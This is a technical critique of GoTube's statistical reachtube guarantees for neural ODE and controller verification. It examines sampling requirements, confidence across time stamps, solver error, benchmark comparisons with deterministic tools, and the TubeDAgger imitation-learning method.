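A mean gives much weaker protection. In the dx/dt = x² example, the mean slope over all pairs is 16.9, about half the worst slope. More samples weaken the protection further, because the confidence interval narrows around the mean and Δλ falls towards 16.9.

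The thesis and the paper report the same tube volumes, so readers cannot tell from the results alone which definition produced them. Anyone who relies on a GoTube confidence level should check how the code they run computes Δλ.

### The dispute over CLEVER

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) places GoTube among methods that estimate local expansion or Lipschitz-like quantities and use them to build probabilistic tubes. A similar estimate caused a dispute in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

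The CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), estimates how far an input must move before a classifier's answer can change. A guaranteed lower bound on that distance would be the classifier's margin (the score of the chosen class minus that of a rival) divided by a local Lipschitz constant of the margin. CLEVER samples gradients of the margin in a ball around the input, keeps the largest norm from each batch, fits an extreme value distribution with a finite upper limit to these norms, and uses the fitted limit as the Lipschitz constant.

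Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) that an estimate of a lower bound may exceed the true value, in which case it guarantees nothing. The paper's example of gradient masking is a network that first passes its input through a staircase function. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the samples suggest that the output hardly changes, but a small move across a step can change the answer.

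Weng and colleagues responded later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. They showed how to apply the score to networks with non-differentiable input transformations by substituting a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. They also developed a version of the score that uses second derivatives.

This response deals with masking when the evaluator knows which component causes it and can replace that component. It does not address the more general objection that sampled gradients cannot rule out a steep region between the samples. A staircase function has jumps, so it has no Lipschitz constant and the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. But a smooth function with very steep, narrow steps satisfies the theory's assumptions and is just as hard to sample.

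The flow with two destinations is such a function. It is smooth, but by t = 10 it looks almost like a single step. The step comes from the dynamics, so there is no separate component to replace. Goodfellow's general point therefore applies to GoTube, and arguably matters more there, because GoTube attaches a specific probability to its result. GoTube also uses a quantile of the fitted distribution, which is lower than the fitted upper limit that CLEVER would use.

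### The sampling margin at 99 percent

At 99 percent confidence, even the sound part of the proof needs about 105,000 independent maxima for the cap theorem and about 475,000 for the convergence theorem, as calculated in the previous section.

By the same formula, the 10,000 separate pairs in the Dubins car run support a cap theorem at 97.1 percent confidence and a convergence theorem at 94.3 percent, assuming one pair per maximum and a perfect fit. A tube with 99 percent confidence would need at least 950,000 trajectories for the pairs alone, nearly 50 times the number of samples reported for the run.

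Besides the dependence between pairs that share points, the repeated estimation of Δλ is a problem. GoTube recomputes Δλ after every batch and stops as soon as p̄ is high enough, so it is more likely to stop when Δλ happens to be too small. The error allowance in the proof covers a single estimate made with a fixed number of maxima. A user could fix both problems by estimating Δλ once per time stamp from a separate set of pairs, although the result would still be a quantile.

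### The whole ball or any m points

The preprint's convergence theorem covers the whole initial ball, as a reachtube requires, but the published theorem covers only m points from it, "for any" such set. The strength of the published claim depends on how the points are chosen. If it holds for every set fixed in advance, it also holds for a set that contains the true maximiser, so it is as strong as the preprint's claim. If the points are random, it is much weaker. The second reading fits better because Δλ is constructed from m random pairs, but the theorem's wording allows the first.

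In the hidden cone example, the tube misses the tip of the cone in 73 percent of runs after 206 samples, so a 95 percent claim about the whole ball is false. But at most 0.07 percent of the circle leads outside a tube of radius 1.1. If we draw 50 new random starting states from the circle, the chance that the tube is too small and one of them leaves it is only 2.6 percent, so a 95 percent claim about those 50 states is true.

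The paper gives no value of m for its experiments, so readers cannot restate the published confidence levels in terms of a specific number of random starting states.

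## What a 99 percent tube says and what can be decided from it

Suppose the stated confidence at one time stamp is correct, despite the problems with the stopping rule and Δλ. Then the random sampling procedure that produces a 99 percent reachset gives a radius of at least m\* in at least 99 percent of runs. Any single reachset either contains all the states reachable at that time or misses some, and the user cannot tell which.

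### What the 1 percent refers to

Neubauer describes the guarantee as a given probability, such as 99 percent, that the reachable states are inside the reachtube. This is the probability that a run succeeds, meaning that the tube contains every trajectory at a given time stamp. It does not mean that one trajectory in a hundred leaves the tube. If the run fails, γ does not limit how many trajectories are outside or how far they go.

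The earlier examples show how different failures can be. With both the hidden cone and the flow with two destinations, a failed run leaves out only a tiny share of the starting states. With the hidden cone, the worst trajectory ends less than 5 percent beyond the reported radius, but with the two destinations it ends more than a thousand times farther away than the radius allows. (The number of samples does limit the share of random starting states that can be outside, but this is mass coverage, a separate guarantee.)

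A small share of missed starting states is also not very reassuring if the real starting states are not random. If a badly calibrated sensor makes the system always start in the region that a failed run missed, every real trajectory leaves the tube.

The chance that a system is unsafe after passing a check depends on how many of the checked systems were unsafe to begin with. That number cannot be determined from γ, so the chance need not be 1 percent. Suppose an engineer checks 1,000 controllers, 900 of which are unsafe, and each unsafe one has a 1 percent chance of passing. On average, 9 unsafe controllers pass. If all 100 safe ones pass too, about 8 percent of the approved controllers are unsafe.

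The true maximum is certain to be at least the reported radius divided by μ, because that quotient, m̄, is the distance of an actual trajectory. In the linear example, a 99 percent reachset with radius 0.181 and μ = 1.1 means that some trajectory certainly reaches 0.165, and that none goes beyond 0.181 unless the bound failed in this run.

### Comparison with a deterministic enclosure

Gruenbacher and colleagues themselves call the statistical guarantee a weaker notion of conservativeness. It is weaker on most points, but it says more about how tight the radius is:

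| Claim | Deterministic enclosure (LRT-NG) | 99 percent reachset (GoTube) |
|---|---|---|
| The set contains every state reachable at this time stamp. | Proved | True in at least 99 percent of runs |
| All the reachsets in the tube are correct. | Proved | Depends on the error probabilities at all time stamps |
| A second run gives the same set. | Yes | Usually not |
| The radius is close to the smallest one possible for this centre and metric. | No guarantee | At most μ times the smallest |
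| Some trajectory goes nearly as far as the radius. | Unknown | One reaches the radius divided by μ |
| The set allows for solver and rounding errors. | Yes | No |
| The tube covers the times between time stamps. | Only with an added step | Only with an added step |
| The tube covers starting states outside the initial ball. | No | No |

"Proved" here assumes that the software has no bugs and that the equations describe the real system. The statistical guarantee needs both assumptions too.

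### From one time stamp to the whole tube

In the SLR paper, Gruenbacher and colleagues state the guarantee for a single reachset and add that it "holds also for the whole Reachtube", because a reachtube is a series of reachsets. This is true if it means that each reachset on its own is correct with confidence 1 − γ, but it does not follow that all of them are correct together with that confidence.

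SLR draws new samples at every time stamp, so failures at different time stamps are independent. If each of 50 reachsets has a 5 percent chance of being too small, all 50 are large enough with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7 percent. Even with 99 percent confidence at each time stamp, that probability is only 61 percent.

The GoTube theorem also covers only one time stamp at a time. The repository's guide calls the output of its neural cartpole example a 95 percent confidence reachtube, but the command sets γ = 0.05 for each of 50 reachsets.

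A bound that holds however the failures are related is simply the sum of the error probabilities:

Pr(at least one reachset is too small) ≤ γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_k.

For 50 time stamps at γ = 0.05, the sum is 2.5, which gives no guarantee for the whole tube because a probability can never exceed 1. To get 95 percent confidence for the whole tube, the user can set γ = 0.05/50 = 0.001 at each time stamp. Using the independence of SLR's samples would only relax this to 0.00103.

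This correction multiplies SLR's N_max by only 2.3. A ten-second tube with a reachset every 0.01 seconds has 1,000 time stamps and needs γ = 0.00005 at each, which raises the factor to only 3.3.

The number of maxima GoTube needs to estimate Δλ grows roughly as 1/γ². At γ = 0.001, the convergence theorem requires about 66 million independent maxima, compared with 13,400 at γ = 0.05. Each maximum takes at least one pair of trajectories, so the estimate alone would need more than 130 million trajectories.

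Most of this computation is avoidable. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the whole distribution function, but Δλ depends on only one quantile. An implementation could instead use the largest of n independent maxima as Δλ. The probability that all n fall below the quantile at level q is qⁿ, which becomes small enough with about 33,000 maxima at γ = 0.001. The result would still describe random pairs rather than the worst pair.

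### Whether reusing samples helps

GoTube keeps its samples from one time stamp to the next, so its failures at different time stamps are not independent. This can make the whole tube much more likely to be correct. In the linear example with μ = 1.1, any sample that makes the radius large enough at time 1 also makes it large enough at every earlier time. With the same ten samples at all 50 time stamps between 0 and 1, the whole tube is correct 96 percent of the time, the same as for the last reachset alone. With ten new samples at every time stamp, it is correct only about 35 percent of the time.

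But reusing samples does not help if the trajectories that end up farthest away start in a different small region of the sphere at each time stamp. The samples then have to hit 50 separate regions. If they miss each one with probability 5 percent, they hit all 50 only about 8 percent of the time, much as fresh samples would. A user rarely knows beforehand which case applies, so the sum is the only safe general bound.

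An implementation could also improve the tube by using extra batches drawn at late time stamps to update the earlier radii. GoTube integrates the trajectories in these batches from time 0, so they pass through all the earlier time stamps, where the implementation could record their distances. Since this can only increase m̄, it never makes a correct reachset too small.

### The times between time stamps

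Suppose a state circles the origin once per second and the user asks for a reachset every second. Every reachset surrounds the starting point, so an obstacle on the opposite side of the circle never touches the tube. No choice of γ would reveal the collision, because each reachset is correct at its own time.

Cyranka and colleagues described the original LRT as "not sound in the continuous setting" for this reason. Their enlarged balls, which bound how far a trajectory can travel in one step, also work with a statistical reachset. If the reachset is correct, the enlarged ball certainly covers the step, so the error probability does not increase. The user still needs a guaranteed bound on the speed, because sampling could miss the fastest state.

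For systems whose equations do not depend on time, Cyranka and colleagues also show that the same ball covers an equally long period before the time stamp. Each ball therefore has to cover only half a step in each direction. In the linear example, no state within distance Δ of the origin moves faster than Δ. With a reachset radius of 0.1814 and time stamps 0.02 apart, the condition is

0.1814 + 0.01·Δ ≤ Δ,

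which gives Δ = 0.1832, an increase of 1 percent. With time stamps 0.2 apart, the increase is 11 percent. These increases are small partly because the centre stays still in this example.

The tube also bounds trajectories only up to the horizon T, unless the system's equations do not depend on time and the last reachset lies inside the initial ball. In that case, every trajectory is back in the initial ball at time T, and the same tube applies again from there. Repeating the tube adds no error probability, because if it is correct once, it is correct in every later cycle.

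### Solver error

The theorems concern exact trajectories, but GoTube computes approximate ones. Suppose we knew that no computed state, including the centre, is more than e from the exact one. A computed distance could then be too small by up to 2e, and the computed centre could be off by another e. A safe radius would be

μ·(m̄ + 2e) + e,

where m̄ is now the computed sample maximum. With μ = 1.1, this adds 3.2e.

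The solver tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ can't be used as e, because the flow can later magnify the error from each step. However, it magnifies early errors at about the same rate as the initial ball. If the initial radius is 10⁻⁴, the errors start about a million times smaller than the ball and will probably stay much smaller. Solver error matters more if the user loosens the tolerances, or if the flow shrinks the ball so much that newer errors are no longer negligible.

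To get a guaranteed e, the user could run a validated integrator on the centre and on every sample. Each integration starts from a single point, so the boxes should stay much smaller than those LRT-NG needs to enclose the whole initial ball. Validated integration would still be much slower than GoTube's ordinary solver.

### Starting states outside the ball

Users may overestimate what the initial ball covers. If the measurement error in each of 12 variables can be up to 10⁻⁴, the possible starting states form a box whose corners are 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ from the centre. The ball needs that radius, instead of 10⁻⁴, to cover the whole box.

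If the system includes a neural controller, the tube applies only when the controller's neurons also start within the initial ball. Neubauer combines the neurons and the physical variables into one state, in which the neurons' starting values are a function of the physical starting state. The ball covers only neuron values close to these. After the controller has run for a minute, its neurons may have very different values even if the cart and pole are back where they started, so the tube may not apply to that state.

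A larger ball, or several balls that together cover all the relevant states, would close this gap. With several balls, the user has to add up the error probabilities of all the tubes.

### Checking a reachset against unsafe states

Once the user has specified the unsafe states, they can use a reachset to make one of several decisions. Let u be the distance from the centre to the nearest unsafe state.

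1. **If u is greater than μ·m̄, accept the reachset.** The ball does not touch the unsafe states, so the system is safe at this time stamp with the stated confidence.
2. **Otherwise, look for a trajectory that really is unsafe.** If a sample ends in an unsafe state, the system is unsafe, and γ plays no part in that conclusion. The user should repeat the integration with a validated solver to rule out numerical error.
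3. **If there is no such trajectory and u is greater than m̄, lower μ below u/m̄ and continue sampling.**
4. **If u is at most m̄, try something other than a lower μ.** A ball of radius m̄ already touches the unsafe states, and more samples can only raise m̄.

The second step needs more than the samples GoTube already has, because they all start on the surface of the initial ball. Suppose the unsafe states in the linear example form a small disc of radius 0.01 around the origin. Every trajectory from the surface ends outside this disc, but the central trajectory stays inside it. A search for unsafe trajectories should therefore include starting states from the interior. It should also minimise the distance to the unsafe states, since the trajectory farthest from the centre may be moving away from them.

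The third step is better than guessing a lower μ. If the unsafe states in the linear example begin at distance 0.17 and m̄ is 0.1649, μ must be below 1.031. With μ = 1.03 and γ = 0.05, N_max is 312, which is manageable. But in 12 dimensions, halving μ − 1 multiplies N_max by about 2,000, so a narrow margin can make this step impractical.

In the fourth case, the shape of the reachset may be the problem. Suppose states with x2 ≥ 0.1 are unsafe. The round reachset of radius 0.181 touches them, and so would a disc of radius m̄. But no trajectory from the initial disc has an x2 above 0.037 at time 1, and an ellipse in LRT-NG's metric would show this. Splitting the initial ball also gives smaller reachsets, but covering a 12-dimensional ball takes at least 4,096 balls of half its radius.

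A deterministic tool can settle some of the remaining cases, especially if the conflict comes early or the initial ball is small. For the neural cartpoles, it would probably not help with a conflict at five seconds, because LRT-NG's published tubes last a second or less.

Deterministic tubes can also raise false alarms. Neubauer shows a box of unsafe states that touches LRT-NG's tube for the Dubins car but not GoTube's, and calls this a false positive because the sampled trajectories stay out of the box. That is good evidence, but it is not a proof, because the conclusion has only the confidence of the sampling method.

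### When refinement costs confidence

Lowering μ in stages gives the procedure several chances to accept an unsafe system. The first radius may be too small, or the first may be large enough and the second too small. If each stage has an error probability of γ, two stages can have a total error probability of up to 2γ.

The user can avoid this extra error by choosing the smallest acceptable μ and drawing enough samples for it before checking anything. If 1.03·m̄ is at least m\*, then so are 1.1·m̄ and 1.2·m̄, so one error probability covers all three checks. However, the user has to draw the largest sample even when μ = 1.2 would have been enough.

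Alternatively, the user can sample in stages and divide γ between them, for example γ/2 for the first stage, γ/4 for the second and γ/8 for the third. The total never exceeds γ, however many stages there are. This is usually better, because halving γ from 0.05 to 0.025 raises N_max by only 23 percent.

Repeating a run until the tube avoids the unsafe states raises the chance of accepting an unsafe system. If each run has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accepting one, the chance that at least one of ten independent runs does so is 40 percent. The same problem arises if an engineer retrains a controller until one version passes. With 20 unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64 percent.

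Keeping the largest radius from several independent runs raises the confidence at a given time stamp, because the result is too small only if every run's radius is too small. Two runs at 90 percent confidence therefore give 99 percent.

### What to report with a tube

A tube's plot and a confidence level are not enough for someone else to judge a safety claim. The report should also include:

- the centre, radius and metric of the initial ball, with the units or scaling of each variable and the starting values of any neurons;
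- the number and spacing of the time stamps, and whether the tube covers the times between them;
- γ at each time stamp and the resulting bound for the whole tube;
- μ, m̄ and the number of samples at each time stamp, and whether the samples were reused;
- how the software computed the Lipschitz information, including the number of pairs if it estimated Δλ;
- the solver, its tolerances and any allowance for numerical error;
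- the unsafe states and the smallest gap between them and the tube;
- every run, refinement and earlier version of the controller, including those that failed the check.

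## How tight the tubes are and how far they scale

Gruenbacher and colleagues tested GoTube on systems, initial radii and horizons from the LRT-NG experiments. Each run had one GPU and a limit of one hour, except in the experiments that trade running time for volume. All comparisons with other tools used μ = 1.1. The researchers measured tightness by the average volume of a tube's reachsets, a figure that is easy to misread in high dimensions.

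### Reading a volume

We can compare tube radii in n dimensions by taking the n-th root of the volume ratio. On the cartpole with the LTC controller, LRT-NG's volume is about 9,000 times GoTube's, which in 12 dimensions is a factor of only 2.1 in radius. The tightness factor alone triples the volume in 12 dimensions.

The table compares GoTube's 99 percent tubes with the smallest deterministic tube for each system. The last column is GoTube's width per dimension divided by the deterministic tube's, so a value below 1 means GoTube's tube is tighter.

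| System (dimensions) | Smallest deterministic volume | GoTube's volume | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brusselator (2) | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ (Flow\*) | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94 |
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ (Flow\*) | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 |
| Cardiac cell (2) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ (LRT-NG) | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.41 |
| Dubins car (3) | 0.045 (Flow\*) | 0.026 | 0.83 |
| Robot arm (4) | 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹ (LRT-NG) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.33 |
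| Cartpole, neural ODE (12) | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ (LRT-NG) | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 0.29 |
| Cartpole, LTC network (12) | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ (LRT-NG) | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.47 |

The deterministic volumes are guaranteed by proof, while GoTube's hold with a stated confidence at each time stamp. On the Brusselator, Flow\*'s enclosure is only 7 percent wider than GoTube's, so there is little reason to give up the proof. The case for GoTube is much stronger on the neural cartpoles.

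The published comparison appears to give the wrong volume for the original LRT on the Van der Pol oscillator. It lists 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, the same as for Flow\* and GoTube, but Gruenbacher and colleagues had reported 3.7 × 10⁻³ in the LRT-NG paper. The smaller number was probably copied by mistake from Flow\*'s entry in that row.

GoTube's worst result is on the cardiac cell, where LRT-NG's tube is about 11 times smaller. The shape of the reachsets probably explains this. GoTube's average area is that of a disc with radius 1.17 × 10⁻⁴, slightly larger than the initial disc, while LRT-NG's average area is less than an eighth of the initial disc's. The flow seems to squash the disc in one direction but barely change its length in the other, and a round reachset has to cover that full length.

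Gruenbacher and colleagues suggest a very small μ for small systems and short horizons. Here, even reducing μ to 1 would cut the area by only 17 percent. GoTube's ellipsoid option would probably help much more.

### The robot arm over time

An average over the whole horizon can also hide when a tube is tight. The robot arm results for separate periods show this:

| Period | Initial radius | LRT-NG | GoTube (99%) | Relative width |
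|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3.5 s | 0.005 | 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.37 |
| 3.5–40 s | 0.005 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.97 |
| 10–40 s | 0.005 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.36 |
| 0–2.5 s | 0.05 | 9.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 |
| 0–0.1 s | 0.5 | 2.26 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The arm settles, so its reachsets are largest at the start. The first 3.5 seconds contribute about 99 percent of GoTube's 40-second average. LRT-NG has the smaller average because its tube is tighter in that period, but after 10 seconds its tube is almost three times as wide as GoTube's.

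GoTube also does better with larger initial balls. With a radius of 0.5, the initial ball has a volume of 0.308. GoTube's reported volume is 0.45, which equals 0.308 × 1.1⁴, so nearly all of the excess over the initial volume comes from the tightness factor. LRT-NG's average volume over only a tenth of a second is seven times that of the initial ball.

### Longer horizons

GoTube's most impressive results are on the two neural cartpoles, where LRT, CAPD, Flow\* and LRT-NG all blew up before 10 seconds. GoTube reached 10 seconds with μ = 1.1 and a stated confidence of 95 percent. Its tubes had an average volume of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ with the neural ODE controller and 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ with the LTC controller.

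A 12-dimensional ball with a volume of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ has a radius of 0.026, which is 1.5 degrees in the pole's angle. Some reachsets must be larger than the average, but they cannot be much wider because volume grows steeply with radius. Even if one of 500 reachsets had all of their combined volume, its radius would be 0.043, or 2.5 degrees. The CartPole-v1 environment counts a tilt of more than 12 degrees as a failure, so a tube this size is tight enough to be useful, provided it contains all the trajectories.

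On the Dubins car, the deterministic tubes blew up at around 20 seconds. GoTube continued to 40 seconds with 20,000 samples and a stated confidence of 99 percent, and took one hour to run.

Gruenbacher and colleagues say that GoTube can handle an arbitrary time horizon, because each additional time stamp takes about as long to compute as the last. This is plausible for a system that settles down, but they describe the Dubins car's trajectories as chaotic. In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially until they are about as far apart as the system allows. The stretching factor keeps growing after the largest distance levels off, so the caps keep shrinking. In three dimensions, doubling the stretching factor quadruples SLR's N_max. The time per step can therefore stay constant only if the algorithm stops adding the samples that a worst-case guarantee would require.

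### Paying for a smaller tube

Gruenbacher and colleagues also ran GoTube with different values of μ on three new models, without the one-hour limit. In the first, a recurrent neural network stabilises an unstable linear system. In the second, a network balances a pendulum by applying torque to it. The third, which has 16 state variables, is a network trained to reproduce an oscillation. The time horizon was 10 seconds for the first two models and 2 seconds for the third.

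Lowering μ reduced the volume and increased the running time, as expected. For the oscillatory model, the largest plotted volume is roughly 80 times the smallest, and the longest running time is more than an hour. But in 16 dimensions, a tube with 80 times the volume has only 1.3 times the radius. An extra hour of computation is worth it if the wider tube barely touches an unsafe region, but usually not otherwise.

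The published paper gives the smallest volume for this model as 2.1 × 10⁻³ in the text and 2.1 × 10⁻³⁸ in the figure caption. These volumes correspond to balls of radius 0.74 and 0.005. The caption is probably right, because Gruenbacher and colleagues give the same number in the preprint's caption, and dropping the 8 from its exponent produces the number in the text.

### How many samples the guarantee would need

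SLR's N_max is a number of random samples that is enough in the worst case. With a minimum cap radius of one tenth of the initial radius and γ = 0.05, it grows as follows:

| Dimensions | N_max |
|---|---|
| 2 | 93 |
| 3 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 14,000 |
| 12 | 2.6 trillion |
| 16 | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

Simulating 2.6 trillion trajectories would take about 15,000 years at the Dubins car's rate of 20,000 an hour. GoTube's runs finish within an hour because the stopping rule uses the running estimate, which counts the large caps where the distance is small. In the 12-dimensional linear example, this estimate reached 95 percent when the true success rate was 8 percent.

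The published confidence levels for the 12- and 16-dimensional models therefore depend entirely on the running estimate. They could still be right for these systems, because the largest distances may occupy a much bigger part of the sphere than in the worst case, but the experiments don't establish that they do.

The LTC cartpole results give some evidence that the sample maximum, m̄, had not converged. The average volume is 2.6 × 10⁻³⁷ at 90 percent confidence and 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ at 99 percent. Both runs used the same μ, so the difference must come from m̄, which was at least 5 percent larger in the 99 percent run at one or more time stamps. The 90 percent run therefore missed the true maximum by at least 5 percent there, and the 99 percent run may have fallen short as well. Setting μ = 1.1 can make up for a shortfall of at most 9 percent.

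We can also solve the formula for the μ that a realistic number of samples would justify. In 12 dimensions, 10,000 samples give 95 percent confidence at one time stamp if every cap has a radius of at least 0.61·δ0. In the best case, where the first sample's distance equals the largest stretching factor times δ0, μ = 1.61 is enough. The resulting tube would be 46 percent wider than one with μ = 1.1, but still narrower than LRT-NG's on both neural cartpoles.

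GoTube's lead on the LTC cartpole almost disappears if the largest stretching factor is twice as large as in the best case, because μ then has to be 2.2. The user also needs a guaranteed bound on the stretching factor, which requires the interval computation that GoTube was designed to avoid.

The sample requirement is easier to meet for the Dubins car because it has only three dimensions. Its 20,000 samples would be enough for 99 percent confidence with μ = 1.1 if the largest stretching factor times δ0 were at most 3.3 times the first sample's distance. This condition may hold early on, but it becomes unlikely once the trajectories have spread out chaotically.

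Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows very large when μ − 1 or γ is very small, and that the dimension affects performance exponentially. They still conclude that overapproximation is the bigger problem in high dimensions, because GoTube outperformed the symbolic tools "in all cases". Their results for the cardiac cell and the robot arm contradict this. More importantly, they count overapproximation against the deterministic tools but don't count missing samples against GoTube, even though the missing samples make its tubes look tighter.

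### Independent comparisons

*Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) introduces NNVODE, a deterministic tool, and compares it with GoTube, Flow\* and JuliaReach, a deterministic library. This comparison is much less favourable to GoTube. The table gives some of the running times in seconds:

| System | Horizon | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
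| Nonlinear spiral, radius 0.01 | 10 s | 106 | 59 | 47 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | 140 | 28 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 0.1 s | 183 | 3.2 | 68 |
| Cartpole | 1 s | 1,591 | 14 | 404 |
| Cartpole | 2 s | 3,066 | 36 | 835 |

GoTube produced the largest sets in most cases, and the gap grew with model complexity. JuliaReach produced the smallest sets on everything except a linear spiral.

The most important results are for cartpole, a system from the LRT-NG paper that appears to be the 12-dimensional one with a neural ODE controller. Two deterministic tools enclosed it for 2 seconds, twice as long as LRT-NG's published tube, and JuliaReach needed only 36 seconds of computation. So the failure of LRT-NG, CAPD and Flow\* on this system does not mean that all deterministic methods fail on it. The comparison stops at 2 seconds, though, and does not show whether JuliaReach could reach 10 seconds.

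The settings put GoTube at a disadvantage. The paper lists a desktop computer with a four-core Intel processor and doesn't mention a GPU, which GoTube relies on for its speed. The GoTube runs also used μ = 1.5, which makes a tube 36 percent wider than μ = 1.1 does for the same samples. According to the paper, its researchers were not experts in every tool and tried only three to five parameter combinations for each benchmark. A fair test would rerun GoTube with μ = 1.1 on a GPU, but that might not close the almost hundredfold gap in running time.

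The timings support one of GoTube's claims, since its running time on the cartpole grows almost linearly with the time horizon, at about 1,500 seconds for each simulated second.

GoTube returned no result on the linear spiral, the simplest system in the comparison. The paper does not explain why, but it is possibly because the printed formula for the cap radius fails when Δλ is zero, as it is for a linear system. If this is the cause, the rearranged formula would fix it, but the software would also have to skip fitting an extreme value distribution to slopes that are all zero.

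### Newer deterministic tools

Deterministic tools have improved since then. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) presents a verifier that first simulates sample states to look for a violation. If it finds none, it computes a box that encloses all final states. If that box is not entirely safe, the verifier splits the initial set and tries again on the parts. It returns "safe", "falsified" or "unknown".

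The box comes from a method called mixed monotonicity. The software builds a system with twice as many variables, half following the lower bounds of the states and half following the upper bounds, and solves it once to get the box. *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) describes the method as a trade-off between tightness and efficiency. Speed matters here because each split requires new boxes.

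The method has limits that matter for the neural cartpoles. It needs bounds on the Jacobian over the whole tube, and TNODEV gets these from a preliminary tube computed by another tool, CORA. If CORA's tube blows up, the bounds become useless. Splitting a 12-dimensional box in half along every axis produces 4,096 parts. Unless the software uses a validated solver for the doubled system, the box does not account for numerical error, and neither does GoTube's tube.

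Sayed and colleagues argue that probabilistic tubes can suit runtime monitoring but not safety-critical systems, where any non-zero probability of missing unsafe behaviour is unacceptable. That standard is hard to meet, since even a deterministic proof holds only if the software and the system model are correct. A stronger objection to GoTube is that its stated probability may be far from the real one.

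GoTube's use of GPUs is no longer unusual. Shen and Chou ran their deterministic JAX framework on one RTX 4090, with 128 random initial sets and a horizon of 10. For a neural network that computes the next state in discrete steps, the framework was about 100 times faster than CROWN, an established method for bounding network outputs, and comparably tight. For continuous-time systems, they compared it with immrax, another JAX tool.

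Neither paper's comparison includes GoTube. *TNODEV* compares its reachable sets with those of CORA and NNV 2.0, the successor to NNVODE. The 2022 comparison is therefore still the most direct independent evidence. Running current deterministic tools on the 10-second cartpoles would be very informative.

### TubeDAgger: deciding when an expert takes over

*TubeDAgger* (October 2025) uses GoTube for imitation learning, in which a novice policy learns to copy an expert policy. A novice that sees only the expert's trajectories does not learn how to recover from its own mistakes, so interactive methods let the novice act and call on the expert when needed.

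An earlier method, LazyDAgger, trains a separate classifier to predict when the novice's action will differ too much from the expert's. TubeDAgger replaces this classifier with a tube around the expert's trajectories. The novice can act differently from the expert as long as it stays in states that are typical of the expert at that time.

At time t, let c be the centre of the reachset, r its radius and A its metric. The algorithm computes the relative distance of the current state s from the centre:

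q = ‖A(s − c)‖ / r.

The expert takes over when q rises above an upper threshold and keeps control until q falls below a lower one. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, it takes over when the state is 80 percent of the way to the edge and hands back control at 50 percent. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. While in control, the expert acts with some added noise, and the algorithm saves the expert's intended actions as training data for the novice.

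A team including Neubauer trained expert policies for simulated robots in Brax, a JAX-based physics simulator. They computed the tubes with γ = 0.2 and an initial radius of 0.1. Each tube took ten minutes to three hours on one GPU, compared with up to 15 minutes for one imitation learning run. However, a single tube can be used for many runs.

The table gives results for LazyDAgger, EnsembleDAgger (which measures disagreement between several networks) and TubeDAgger, in that order. A switch is a change of control between novice and expert. Switches are counted until the novice solves the task.

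| Task | Median reward | Switches, main text | Switches, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 8,013 / 8,066 / 7,740 | 242 / 220 / 187 | 172 / 235 / 10 |
| Half-cheetah | 10,197 / 10,790 / 9,135 | 536 / 109 / 84 | 316 / 66 / 31 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 8,651 / 8,666 / 9,360 | 2,327 / 0 / 0 | 118 / 188 / 0 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,426 / 284 / 32 | 94 / 155 / 0 |

TubeDAgger has the fewest switches in every row, except for one tie. The size of the improvement is unclear because the two tables give different counts. For example, EnsembleDAgger has a mean of exactly 0 switches on the double pendulum in one table and 188 in the other. Averaging cannot explain this difference, so the tables must come from different runs or settings.

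The paper's claim that TubeDAgger maintains the same reward holds for the pendulums but not for the half-cheetah, where its median is 15 percent below EnsembleDAgger's. Fewer switches also do not necessarily mean less work for the expert. TubeDAgger has the highest count of expert actions in the appendix for both the ant and the half-cheetah. The counts are all below 4, so they are probably not in single actions, but the ranking does not support a claim that the expert acted less.

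The choice of thresholds affects how well TubeDAgger performs, although the paper says that users do not need to tune them for each task. With a tube that covers only the observations, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5 gave a median reward of 7,338 on the half-cheetah, while 1 and 0.9 gave −340. Most of the other settings worked reasonably well, so TubeDAgger may be easier to tune than LazyDAgger.

The algorithm is limited in practice because it needs the time stamp that matches the current state. If a walking robot is half a step behind the expert, its normal movement may count as a deviation. A tube that is too narrow leaves the expert in control nearly all the time, and one that is too wide lets the novice stop improving early.

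### Contacts and smoothness

GoTube's theory assumes that the flow is continuous, one-to-one, and differentiable with respect to the starting state. These assumptions are doubtful for the ant and the half-cheetah, whose feet repeatedly hit the ground.

A ball dropped from 1 metre onto a hard floor lands after 0.45 seconds at 4.4 metres per second. At that moment, a ball dropped from slightly lower has already bounced and is moving up, while one dropped from slightly higher is still falling. Their velocities differ by almost 9 metres per second, however close together they started, so the stretching factor has no finite bound.

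Simulators often soften contacts to avoid such jumps. If the bounce takes 10 milliseconds, the sensitivity is finite, but the velocity still changes by about 200 metres per second for each metre of starting height. In free fall, the velocity at a given time does not depend on the starting height. Sampled stretching factors can therefore miss very sharp changes, as in the example of the flow with two destinations.

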